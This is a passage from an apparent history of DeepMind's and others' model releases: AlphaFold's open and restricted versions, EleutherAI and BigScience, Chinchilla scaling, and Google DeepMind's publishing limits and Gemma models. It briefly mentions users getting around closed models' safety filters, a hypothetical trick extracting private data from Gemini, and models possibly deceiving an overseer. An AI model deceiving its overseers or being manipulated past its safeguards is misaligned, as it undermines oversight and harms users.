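DeepMind also ran the program itself and released the results in a free database, which it set up with EMBL-EBI, a publicly funded European institute that looks after much of the world's biological data. The database began with the human proteins and those of some widely studied organisms. By 2023 it covered more than 214 million protein sequences, according to Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues' *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (2023).

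Two estimates of how much this added to knowledge of human proteins differ because they use different baselines. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, started from laboratory results alone, which covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, also counted shapes that researchers could infer from similar proteins. By that broader count, coverage was already 48%, and AlphaFold raised it to 76%. The second comparison is the fairer measure of AlphaFold's contribution, and the gain is still very large for a single release.

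*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports about 4.5 million users of the database's website and more than 18,000 downloads of complete protein sets. By May 2024, scientific papers had cited AlphaFold 2 more than 20,000 times. These figures show wide use, but they don't measure benefit, because a visit or citation may reflect anything from idle curiosity to the development of a new vaccine.

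Researchers' uses of the release are better evidence of its effects. Some used the predictions to interpret X-ray and microscope data that they could not decode without a rough idea of the protein's shape. Others used them in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. Programmers modified AlphaFold 2 to predict how proteins fit together, which DeepMind had not designed it to do. Some of the strongest praise comes from scientists who later protested against AlphaFold 3 and had no reason to flatter DeepMind. They credited the open code with new methods in protein design.

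The public had already paid for much of this success. AlphaFold depended on decades of experimental work, as the Yale biologist Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go*, and most of the results were in public archives. So the free release was partly a return on the public's investment in science, as well as a gift from Google.

Bertoni and colleagues say the AlphaFold database exists to "democratize access" to predictions. It has done so, but it also has to be kept up to date. It fell several years behind UniProt, the main public catalogue of protein sequences, so researchers studying newly described proteins often found no prediction. The 2025 update fixed this, and EMBL and Google DeepMind have renewed their partnership and promised to keep access open.

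### AlphaFold 3 and the scientists' protest

Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to discover drugs with AI, and made Demis Hassabis its chief executive while he kept his job at DeepMind. Most medicines are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does, so besides the protein's shape, a chemist needs to know whether and how a molecule will fit.

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3 together for this purpose. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) described it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It relies less on related sequences than AlphaFold 2 did, and it builds structures by diffusion, a technique that image generators also use. The program starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place. Kahn (2024) reports the companies' own test results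 in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*. AlphaFold 3 was right about 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52% for the best earlier software. For interactions with DNA, it scored 65%, compared with 28%.

This time the companies released neither the code nor the parameters. Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 through a free website, for non-commercial work only and for up to ten predictions a day. The site did not let them test new drug-like molecules, although the paper presented this ability as a main advance.

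Ten scientists objected in a letter to *Nature* that more than 1,000 people eventually signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company getting the prestige of a peer-reviewed paper when nobody could check the results. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The companies published pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms in ordinary language and symbols, but the scientists thought it would take months to turn into a working program.

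*Nature* replied in an editorial that publishing research from private companies spreads knowledge and helps others verify it. Outsiders later used the paper to rebuild the system, which partly supports this argument. But that doesn't excuse the review, since an editor could have given Dunbrack confidential access to the code without making it public.

After more than 500 people had signed, researchers from the two companies promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial work, but only academics could get the parameters, on request, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Academics could now test new drug-like molecules on their own machines, but companies still could not.

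### Biosecurity or business?

Drug-discovery software can also help people design poisons, so there was a possible safety case for restricting AlphaFold 3. *Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when it decides whether authors must share code, but she did not say that biosecurity was the deciding factor for AlphaFold 3.

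Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, gave a commercial reason. He told *Nature*'s reporters that the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", according to The Decoder (2024). On safety, AlphaFold's lead scientist, John Jumper, told Kahn that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed any added risk of bioweapons. A user would still need a laboratory and a good knowledge of biology to make whatever the program suggested.

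The restrictions also fit the commercial explanation better. A ban on commercial use would stop a law-abiding drug company but not a poisoner. The block on new drug-like molecules could have served either purpose, but the companies agreed to let academics get around it within days of a protest about reproducibility. They would probably not have done so if they had thought the danger was serious.

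Restricting the parameters to academics had some safety value, because it left a record of who had them and let the company refuse a suspicious applicant. The check was probably light, since Tom (2024) reported on a University of California, San Francisco mailing list that approval took two or three days. The restriction also mattered only as long as nobody else offered an equivalent model to everyone.

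### Open reproductions

Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2 in 2025 under an open licence that allows commercial use. Unlike AlphaFold 3, it also predicts how tightly a potential drug will bind to its target. In October 2025 the OpenFold group released OpenFold3, its open reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Five drug companies were training OpenFold3 on their private data, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

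By early 2026 such models had come close to matching AlphaFold 3. The restrictions therefore gave Isomorphic a head start, and the public some protection from misuse, for perhaps a year or two. Outsiders could catch up because they had a detailed paper, public training data and enough computing power. DeepMind had supplied the paper, so even its restricted release contributed a good deal to open science.

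### Isomorphic's private engine

Isomorphic Labs has been more secretive about its next system. On 10 February 2026 it announced a "drug design engine" called IsoDDE, which it says more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test. The company published a 27-page report of results but very little about the method. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said IsoDDE's models were "profoundly different" from other efforts, and the company has no plans to explain them, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

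Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance". He was most impressed by its results on molecules very different from those in its training data, but said "we know nothing of the details". Outsiders can't tell, for instance, how much of the gain comes from private data. A scientist at the drug company Takeda suggested that such data may have contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that it was essential, since his own team is still making gains with public data. If Corso is right, open groups may catch up again; otherwise, they may need data that drug companies have little reason to share.

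Outside companies can benefit from IsoDDE through partnerships. Isomorphic has deals with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and in November 2026 it added MSD, which is combining its own data with IsoDDE to look for cancer drugs (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). That month Isomorphic also raised $5 billion, for a total of $7.7 billion over three announced rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

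This secrecy is defensible because clinical trials are expensive and most drugs fail in them, so investors want an advantage over competitors before they pay. A closed model can also produce medicines that help everyone. But none of Isomorphic's drug candidates had entered clinical trials when it raised the money, and in announcing the round Isomorphic Labs (2026) made no commitment about the prices of future drugs or about diseases that mainly affect poor countries. The benefit to patients is still uncertain, whereas biologists could use AlphaFold 2 from the day it was released.

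### Who could do what

The releases differed most in whom they allowed to build on the work and earn money from it.

| Release | Use | Development | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 and its database, 2021 | Anyone | Anyone, though outsiders had to rebuild the training code | Anyone, since January 2022 |
| AlphaFold 3 website, May 2024 | Anyone, within limits | Only the two companies | Only the two companies and their partners |
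| AlphaFold 3 download, November 2024 | Approved academics | Approved academics, non-commercially | Only the two companies and their partners |
| Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, 2025 | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| IsoDDE, 2026 | Isomorphic, and partners through joint projects | Isomorphic | Isomorphic and its partners |

For example, a university chemist in Nairobi looking for a malaria drug could look up the parasite's proteins for free in 2021. In May 2024 she could see how some of them interact with common molecules, but not with a compound she had invented. From that November she could apply for AlphaFold 3's parameters and test her compound. If she then left to start a company, she would lose the right to use AlphaFold 3 and have to switch to an open model such as Boltz-2.

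Permission to earn money does not include a share of Isomorphic's profits, which will go to its shareholders. These include Alphabet, private investors and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. The fund gives British taxpayers a small indirect stake, but most of the people whose taxes paid for the Protein Data Bank have none.

None of the releases gave the public control over DeepMind's decisions. The 50 experts and the scientists who signed the letter could advise the company but not overrule it. The signatories' protest did change its mind, probably because it wanted scientists' respect and needed to recruit them. People who may one day need Isomorphic's drugs have no comparable influence.

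### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). Jumper, who had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, went to Anthropic with two colleagues. Kohli said DeepMind no longer organised its science around single grand challenges. It was focusing on systems powered by Gemini, Google's family of general AI models, that could help scientists with many kinds of research and eventually automate parts of it.

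Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. The database and the prediction website stayed online after DeepMind broke up the team. Moult doubted that the breakup would do much harm, "because other people are now doing it, too". Other researchers can continue the work because they have the code, the papers and their own trained models. If Isomorphic ever abandoned IsoDDE, outsiders would have only a 27-page report to work from.

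## 2020 to 2023: volunteers and public consortia build large language models

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, such as three English words with their French translations. Smaller models were much worse at this, so anyone who wanted to study the ability needed a model of similar size. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a commercial service with a waiting list, and users of the service could send prompts and read the answers but couldn't study the model itself. In September OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

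The paper explained the design well enough for others to try to copy it. The volunteers of EleutherAI began within weeks, and BigScience, a much larger consortium using a French public supercomputer, followed in 2021. DeepMind was also training large language models during this period, and it published papers about them but did not release the models.

### A laboratory on a chat server

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers. Leahy had tried to copy GPT-2 as a student and still had free use of Google's AI chips through the company's programme for researchers. EleutherAI recalled a year later that the founders had not expected to get very far, but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic.

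Anyone could join the server, read almost all of the discussion and offer to help. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes people with no research experience who were leading projects within weeks. It also reports that volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and that better-funded laboratories could take an idea from a public channel and publish it first. The group thought hard before releasing a model, but it could not check every conversation for ideas that might be dangerous to spread, so it relied on its members' judgement.

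### The Pile

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI collected its own. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe the result: 825 gibibytes (about 886 billion bytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources. A model trained on the Pile reads the better sources more than once, which raises their share of the total. These are some of the sources:

| Source | Size (gibibytes) | Times read | Share of training text |
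|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 227 | 1 | 18.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books3 | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| Web pages recommended on Reddit | 63 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 6 | 3 | 1.5% |
| DeepMind's mathematics problems | 8 | 2 | 1.2% |

Books3 came from a private file-sharing site and included many copyrighted books whose authors had not agreed to their use. Those authors could at least find out, because EleutherAI had listed its sources. A writer who suspects that a closed model was trained on her novel usually has to sue to see the evidence. Developers therefore had a legal reason to disclose less. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told a US Senate forum that she spoke every month with another organisation that wanted to be more open but feared the legal uncertainty (Biderman, in *EleutherAI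 on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). EleutherAI has since helped to build a successor, the Common Pile, from openly licensed text.

Large companies used the Pile too. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model partly on it, and Meta used it for its OPT models. The Israeli company AI21 didn't disclose that it had trained its Jurassic-1 model on the Pile. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that EleutherAI's researchers found out by getting Jurassic-1 to reproduce text from the collection, and that AI21 then confirmed it privately.

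### GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI released two small models, both named GPT-Neo, in March 2021. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, followed in June and did about as well as Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling.

EleutherAI's volunteers couldn't buy the chips they needed to train a bigger model. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, agreed to lend them the chips without payment. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, publish the model's weights and try to make a compact version that was cheaper to run. CoreWeave also had a business motive, because it wanted to break what EleutherAI called Microsoft's monopoly. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the project for months. After training began, the volunteers repeatedly forgot to clear storage space for saved copies of the model, and the run crashed.

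In February 2022, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, compared it with a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 and worse on 4, with no clear difference on the other 6. They believed it was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download. But it had only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, and EleutherAI never trained the full-size copy of GPT-3 it had set out to make.

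Black and colleagues acknowledged that free weights did not guarantee access to the model. Running it required two high-end graphics cards or one professional card, and fine-tuning it required far more.

### The argument for releasing the models

EleutherAI's founders thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, yet they decided to give models away. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), which InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy, explains their decision.

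EleutherAI argued that some safety research requires access to a large model's parameters, which researchers outside a few companies did not have. It reasoned that GPT-3 had been in use for a year without disaster, so a model of that size was evidently safe enough to release. It also argued that it was better to study such systems now than after they become dangerous.

EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, because it revealed the important secret, which was how well simply making a model bigger worked. After that, it said, any rich company or government could build one. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and expected them to have the means to train their own models whatever a group of volunteers did. On fake text, it compared language models to Photoshop, arguing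 that society had learned to live with doctored pictures without banning the software.

The first argument has held up best. By 2022, researchers had used EleutherAI's models to study how language models memorise private text and where they store facts, which they could not have done properly through OpenAI's service. But the argument relies on GPT-3 for reassurance. EleutherAI could conclude that a copy was harmless only after OpenAI had taken the risk of building and deploying a model of that size.

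The claim about the worst 1% is a guess, and its accuracy depends on the kind of harm. A state that wants propaganda can certainly train its own model, but a lone poisoner can't, so a free download could help that person a great deal. GPT-J was far too weak to help much with poison, so the mistake, if it was one, did little harm in 2021.

EleutherAI said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with one quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3. It did not specify a threshold between those two sizes in the post.

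### Why Pythia suits research

Researchers soon found limits to what they could learn from EleutherAI's first models. One team studying whether larger models memorise more had to compare GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on slightly different data in different orders. If the largest model memorised the most, the cause could have been its size or these differences in training.

Pythia, which EleutherAI first released in December 2022, removes most of these differences. It has 16 models, two in each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one set of eight on the Pile and the other on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set, every model read the same text in the same order. EleutherAI saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps and one every 1,000 steps to the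 end. Meta's OPT models came with as few as 2 checkpoints and BLOOM's family with as few as 8.

If a researcher finds that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model can reproduce somebody's phone number, she can look up the training step at which the number appeared, test the checkpoints before and after it, and see whether the smaller Pythia models, which were trained on the number at the same step, also memorized it. She could do little of this with an ordinary open-weight model.

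Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind.

The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread evenly through training, although the researchers had expected models to remember recent text best. A developer therefore can't protect sensitive text by placing it early. The researchers still suggest placing it there, because the developer can then notice the problem before paying for the rest of the run.

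To study gender stereotypes, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of their models' training with the same text, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. The retrained models made fewer stereotyped guesses about, say, whether "she" was the nurse or the surgeon, and their general language ability barely declined. On one test, the largest retrained model began to favour answers that went against the stereotype. Scores on the other test fluctuated during training, and the researchers leave open whether the models or the test caused this.

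The third experiment tested models on arithmetic and trivia questions. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on numbers and names that appeared often in their training text, but only after about 45% of training. Smaller models did poorly no matter how often the material appeared.

None of this work needed a frontier model. Pythia was never close to being one, which limits what researchers can learn from it. Some worrying behaviour, such as deceiving an overseer, may appear only in more capable systems or after kinds of training that Pythia never had. But the method also works on bigger models if the developer controls and records the training data. EleutherAI has since used that control to test whether filtering dangerous material out of the training text makes an open model safer.

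### Leahy leaves, and the argument changes

By mid-2022 EleutherAI was close to collapse. Its volunteers had acquired skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and OpenAI and the start-up Stability AI hired several of them. According to EleutherAI, Leahy found that "you can't really get people to do boring things" without paying them. Biderman spent that summer planning a formal institute with support from Stability AI, which also supplied the computing for Pythia. EleutherAI became a non-profit in early 2023. It says it now has 15 full- and part-time staff and still coordinates its work on the public server.

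Leahy had co-founded a safety company, Conjecture, in March 2022. Its staff kept their research confidential unless they had a reason to publish it. A year later he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he went on to campaign for governments to halt work on AGI. He therefore opposed frontier development whether it was done openly or in secret.

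A critique of Conjecture, *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position on releasing LLMs*, faults Leahy for going from one extreme to the other with little public explanation. Leahy replies that EleutherAI never wanted to release everything while he led it. He says it released particular models for particular reasons, avoided pushing the frontier forward and held back some discoveries. The 2021 post supports him on the principle, since it said explicitly that some models should stay private. The critics have a stronger case about his practice, because moving from a server that anyone could read to a company with secrecy as the default is a big change, even if the same belief about danger lay behind both.

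Leahy and EleutherAI kept some ties. *The View from 30,000 Feet*, which announced the non-profit, named him as a future member of its board. But EleutherAI's researchers have defended openness against views like his. Nora Belrose wrote in the group's second retrospective that too many safety researchers think open models bring AGI closer or put it in the wrong hands, and that she disagreed "pretty strongly". Biderman made a fuller case in her statement to the Senate forum, which was not addressed to Leahy. She argued that closed models aren't safe, because users easily get around their safety filters. She added that keeping a model closed hides its dangers from the people best placed to find them, and that companies have suspended the accounts of researchers who tested closed models.

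Biderman is right that outsiders can investigate an open model more thoroughly. That is a good reply to someone who thinks a commercial service makes a model safe, but Leahy doesn't think so. He objects to anyone building the most powerful systems, and letting outsiders inspect them afterwards does not address that objection. In August 2026 Biderman came surprisingly close to his position, saying on a podcast that nobody should be developing frontier models if the only goal were to make the world as safe as possible (Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Stella Biderman*). She also said she saw no reason to think that wide access to AI would help hackers more than defenders in the long run. She and Leahy still disagree mainly about what to do with models behind the frontier, and how far the people who build open ones can avoid contributing to the race.

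### BigScience and BLOOM

Unlike EleutherAI, BigScience had a budget, a timetable and government support. Hugging Face organised it as a year-long research workshop starting in May 2021, and more than a thousand people from about 60 countries took part. France gave it about €3 million worth of computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The workshop produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. BigScience trained it on 384 chips between March and July 2022.

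About 30 working groups divided up decisions on data, model design, evaluation, ethics, law and other matters. To choose languages, for example, BigScience began with some of the world's most widely spoken ones and recruited native speakers of each. On the advice of language communities, it expanded Swahili to a family of African languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the languages of India more generally. Any three participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the project processed them. The language groups picked most of the text by hand, and the rest came from filtered web pages.

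BLOOM was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The human languages include Basque and Catalan but not German, Japanese or Russian, probably because the selection depended more on who volunteered than on who might need the model. The included languages also had very unequal shares of the text, with Swahili making up about 0.02% and English about 30%.

BigScience's rules gave participants a real say over what the developers built, which is more than DeepMind or OpenAI had offered outsiders. But the participants chose themselves and, as Phang and colleagues point out, they held their discussions on an invitation-only chat service. EleutherAI let anyone watch the discussions on its server, but its rules for sharing decisions were less clear, and the people who turned up and did the work decided what to do.

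Biderman and colleagues tested whether covering so many languages had made BLOOM worse at English. It fell behind comparable models on three of their English tests but not on five others.

BigScience also differed from EleutherAI in how it handled misuse. EleutherAI released Pythia under a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. BigScience let anyone download BLOOM's weights after accepting a "responsible AI licence" with 13 restrictions. Users may not, for example, use BLOOM to give medical advice, predict whether someone will commit a crime, or write text for publication without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who adapts the model has to pass on the same restrictions.

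A hospital or a police force would probably take such a licence seriously because it has lawyers and can be sued, but a fraudster running BLOOM on rented machines would not. The licence is therefore best seen as guidance for respectable organisations. Some of them may have avoided BLOOM because of it, since a company can't always tell in advance whether a useful product will violate the terms.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and the right size for a model

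In December 2021, DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, far more than GPT-3. DeepMind published a long paper on the model's abilities and a separate study of the harms language models could cause, but it did not release the model. A few months later, Black and colleagues complained that laboratories routinely trained large models and wrote papers about them without ever letting outsiders use them.

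In March 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper, which proved more useful to its open competitors than many released models. The paper examined how a developer with a fixed amount of computing should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. OpenAI's research from 2020 had implied that a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. At the scale of the largest models, this came to roughly 20 tokens of text for every parameter.

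A simple formula shows how much difference this makes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of additions and multiplications in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. To predict the next token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. That makes about 6N operations for each token and 6ND for the whole training run.

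| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Operations (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 470 billion | 24 | 0.6 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

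DeepMind built Chinchilla to test its conclusion. The model was a quarter of Gopher's size and took a similar amount of computing to train, yet it beat Gopher on almost every test. On a broad set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, compared with 60% for Gopher.

GPT-NeoX-20B is the odd one out in the table, and its good ratio was an accident. EleutherAI had meant to stop when the model reached the end of the Pile, but it was still improving, so they carried on. (EleutherAI's retrospective says 400 billion tokens. The training settings in the paper, 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens, come to about 470 billion.)

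BLOOM was much too big for its computing budget. If D is 20 times N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Setting this equal to BLOOM's 3.9 × 10^23 operations gives

N = √(3.9 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 57 billion parameters

and about 1.1 trillion tokens. By DeepMind's findings, a model a third of BLOOM's size would have been better for the same computing. It would also have been far easier to use. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, enough to fill five of the 80-gigabyte chips that BigScience trained it on. The smaller model would fit on two. For a university in Nairobi or Hanoi, that could decide whether it can run the model at all.

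BigScience could hardly have known this when it started training BLOOM on 11 March 2022, because the Chinchilla paper appeared on 29 March. BigScience also had only about 341 billion tokens, so training the smaller model would have required more than three passes through the text. Later experiments suggested that up to four passes do little harm. It responded as far as it could mid-run by training BLOOM on 25 billion more tokens, all repeated text. Meta had time to take the result into account, and in February 2023 it described a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same proportions as Chinchilla.

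DeepMind helped open projects without giving them a model, by publishing findings such as the 20-to-1 ratio, which others could use without repeating hundreds of expensive experiments. EleutherAI had similarly said of GPT-3 that the harm came from publishing the paper. *Publication decisions for large language models* supports this view with rough estimates. It estimates that if OpenAI had also published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, and Meta its own GPT-3-sized model about two weeks sooner. By these estimates, keeping the code secret slowed the volunteers more than Meta, which had plenty of experienced engineers.

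A paper is a poor substitute for released models and data when someone wants to check a result or use the system. Several studies had claimed that removing duplicate text improves a model, but Black and colleagues could not confirm this because none of the researchers had released their trained models. Pythia's paired sets of models later let anyone make the comparison, and showed no clear benefit from removing duplicates. When researchers at Epoch AI checked one of Chinchilla's calculations in 2024, they had to read the data points off a published graph. They found an error in the fit, though the corrected version still supported a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

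Mathematicians had to wait for a public model like Minerva, Google's model for mathematics. Google described Minerva in June 2022 but did not let them use it. EleutherAI and several academics worked from the paper to rebuild it, and released their first mathematical models in October 2023, sixteen months later.

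## 2023 to 2026: Google DeepMind after the merger

Google was unprepared for OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, although Google had invented much of the underlying technology. In 2017 Google Brain, an American research team that Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011, had published the Transformer, the network design that almost all large language models use. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, with Demis Hassabis in charge. Two years after losing its bid for independence, DeepMind became responsible for the models that Google's main products would depend on.

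### A merger for speed

In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that a single team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis added that the work demanded "greater speed" and simpler decision-making, and announced a Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research. Hassabis, Shane Legg, Dean and two other research leaders would choose its members from within the organisation, whereas DeepMind's founders had once wanted an independent board.

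The mission also changed from the founders' plan to solve intelligence and then everything else. Hassabis now promised "AI research and products that dramatically improve the lives of billions of people". Google DeepMind still aims to "ensure AI benefits everyone", but products are now one of the main ways it does so. Products spread the use of AI, while its development, profits and governance stay with the company that sells them. Someone who relies on the Gemini app needs Google to keep offering it, unlike a biologist who downloaded AlphaFold 2 and could keep using it whatever DeepMind did next.

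Google kept moving product work into the laboratory. In April 2024 it brought together its model-building teams and researchers on responsible AI there, as Pichai explained in *Building for our AI future*. The Gemini app team followed that October, and Google's *The AI opportunity* gave "fast deployment of our new models" as one reason. In June 2025, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect and prepared to move from London to California. He reported to Hassabis in the first job and directly to Pichai in the second, according to Reuters (2025).

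### Limits on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now.

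The company replied that it had always been committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the laboratory told the newspaper that the changes were meant to help researchers, who were frustrated at spending time on work the company would not approve. The company still published hundreds of papers a year.

A six-month wait is fairly mild. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the Transformer, in June 2018, a year after Brain's paper. If Brain had held the paper for six months, OpenAI might have released that model around the end of 2018. Never publishing the paper could have delayed the model much longer.

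Holding back unflattering results is harder to justify. Suppose a team finds a trick that gets Gemini to reveal users' private data but fails on a competitor's model. A short delay in publishing gives engineers time to fix the flaw. But if the company then shelves the paper to avoid embarrassment, customers can't compare the two models, and other laboratories don't learn to test for the problem.

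Google DeepMind's publications since then broadly fit the newspaper's account. The company has released safety research, including its long 2025 plan for AGI, and in January 2026 it published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. It let other researchers download AlphaGenome's parameters for non-commercial use. It has disclosed less about technology closer to its products. It published a full research paper on the first version of Genie, which generates interactive virtual worlds, in February 2024, but announced Genie 3 in August 2025 with only a blog post. Its reports on Gemini include many test results but not the size of the main models. These are only a few cases, and outsiders cannot count the papers the company held back.

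Researchers also face limits on what they can say after they leave. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a physicist who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, made public an employment agreement that bars researchers from ever sharing negative opinions about the company. Liguori found no clause as restrictive at any other frontier laboratory. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration among London staff about such restrictions. According to Steinhorn, the company is considering amending the clause in existing contracts. It could protect its trade secrets without banning negative opinions.

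### Closed Gemini, open-weight Gemma

Google DeepMind has two families of language models. Gemini, which it launched in December 2023, is closed, so people use it through Google's apps or pay to connect their own software to it. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. The Gemma models are smaller and based on the same research, and anyone can download their weights.

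The first Gemma models, released in February 2024, had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and came with Google's own terms of use. Users had to avoid a list of prohibited uses and pass the same restrictions on to anyone who received a modified version. Google also reserved the right to restrict any use it believed broke these terms. It had little ability to disable copies that people had already downloaded, but a start-up that built a product on Gemma risked a legal dispute with Google.

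In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the software without a list of forbidden uses. This gave outside developers more freedom and more secure rights to earn money from their work. It probably did little to increase misuse, since criminals would have ignored the old terms. Google still keeps the training data secret, so Gemma 4 is open-weight rather than fully open.

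Google's own test results roughly show how far Gemma is behind. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from many fields. The scores below are for models without outside tools.

| Model | Released | Weights | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Closed | 84.0% | 18.8% |
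| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Closed | 94.3% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | April 2026 | Open | 84.3% | 19.5% |

On these two tests, the model Google gave away in April 2026 roughly matched its best closed model from a year earlier. The tests don't cover everything a model does, and a small model may fall further behind on long tasks. By August 2026 Google was working on a stronger closed model, Gemini 4, which would probably widen the gap again.

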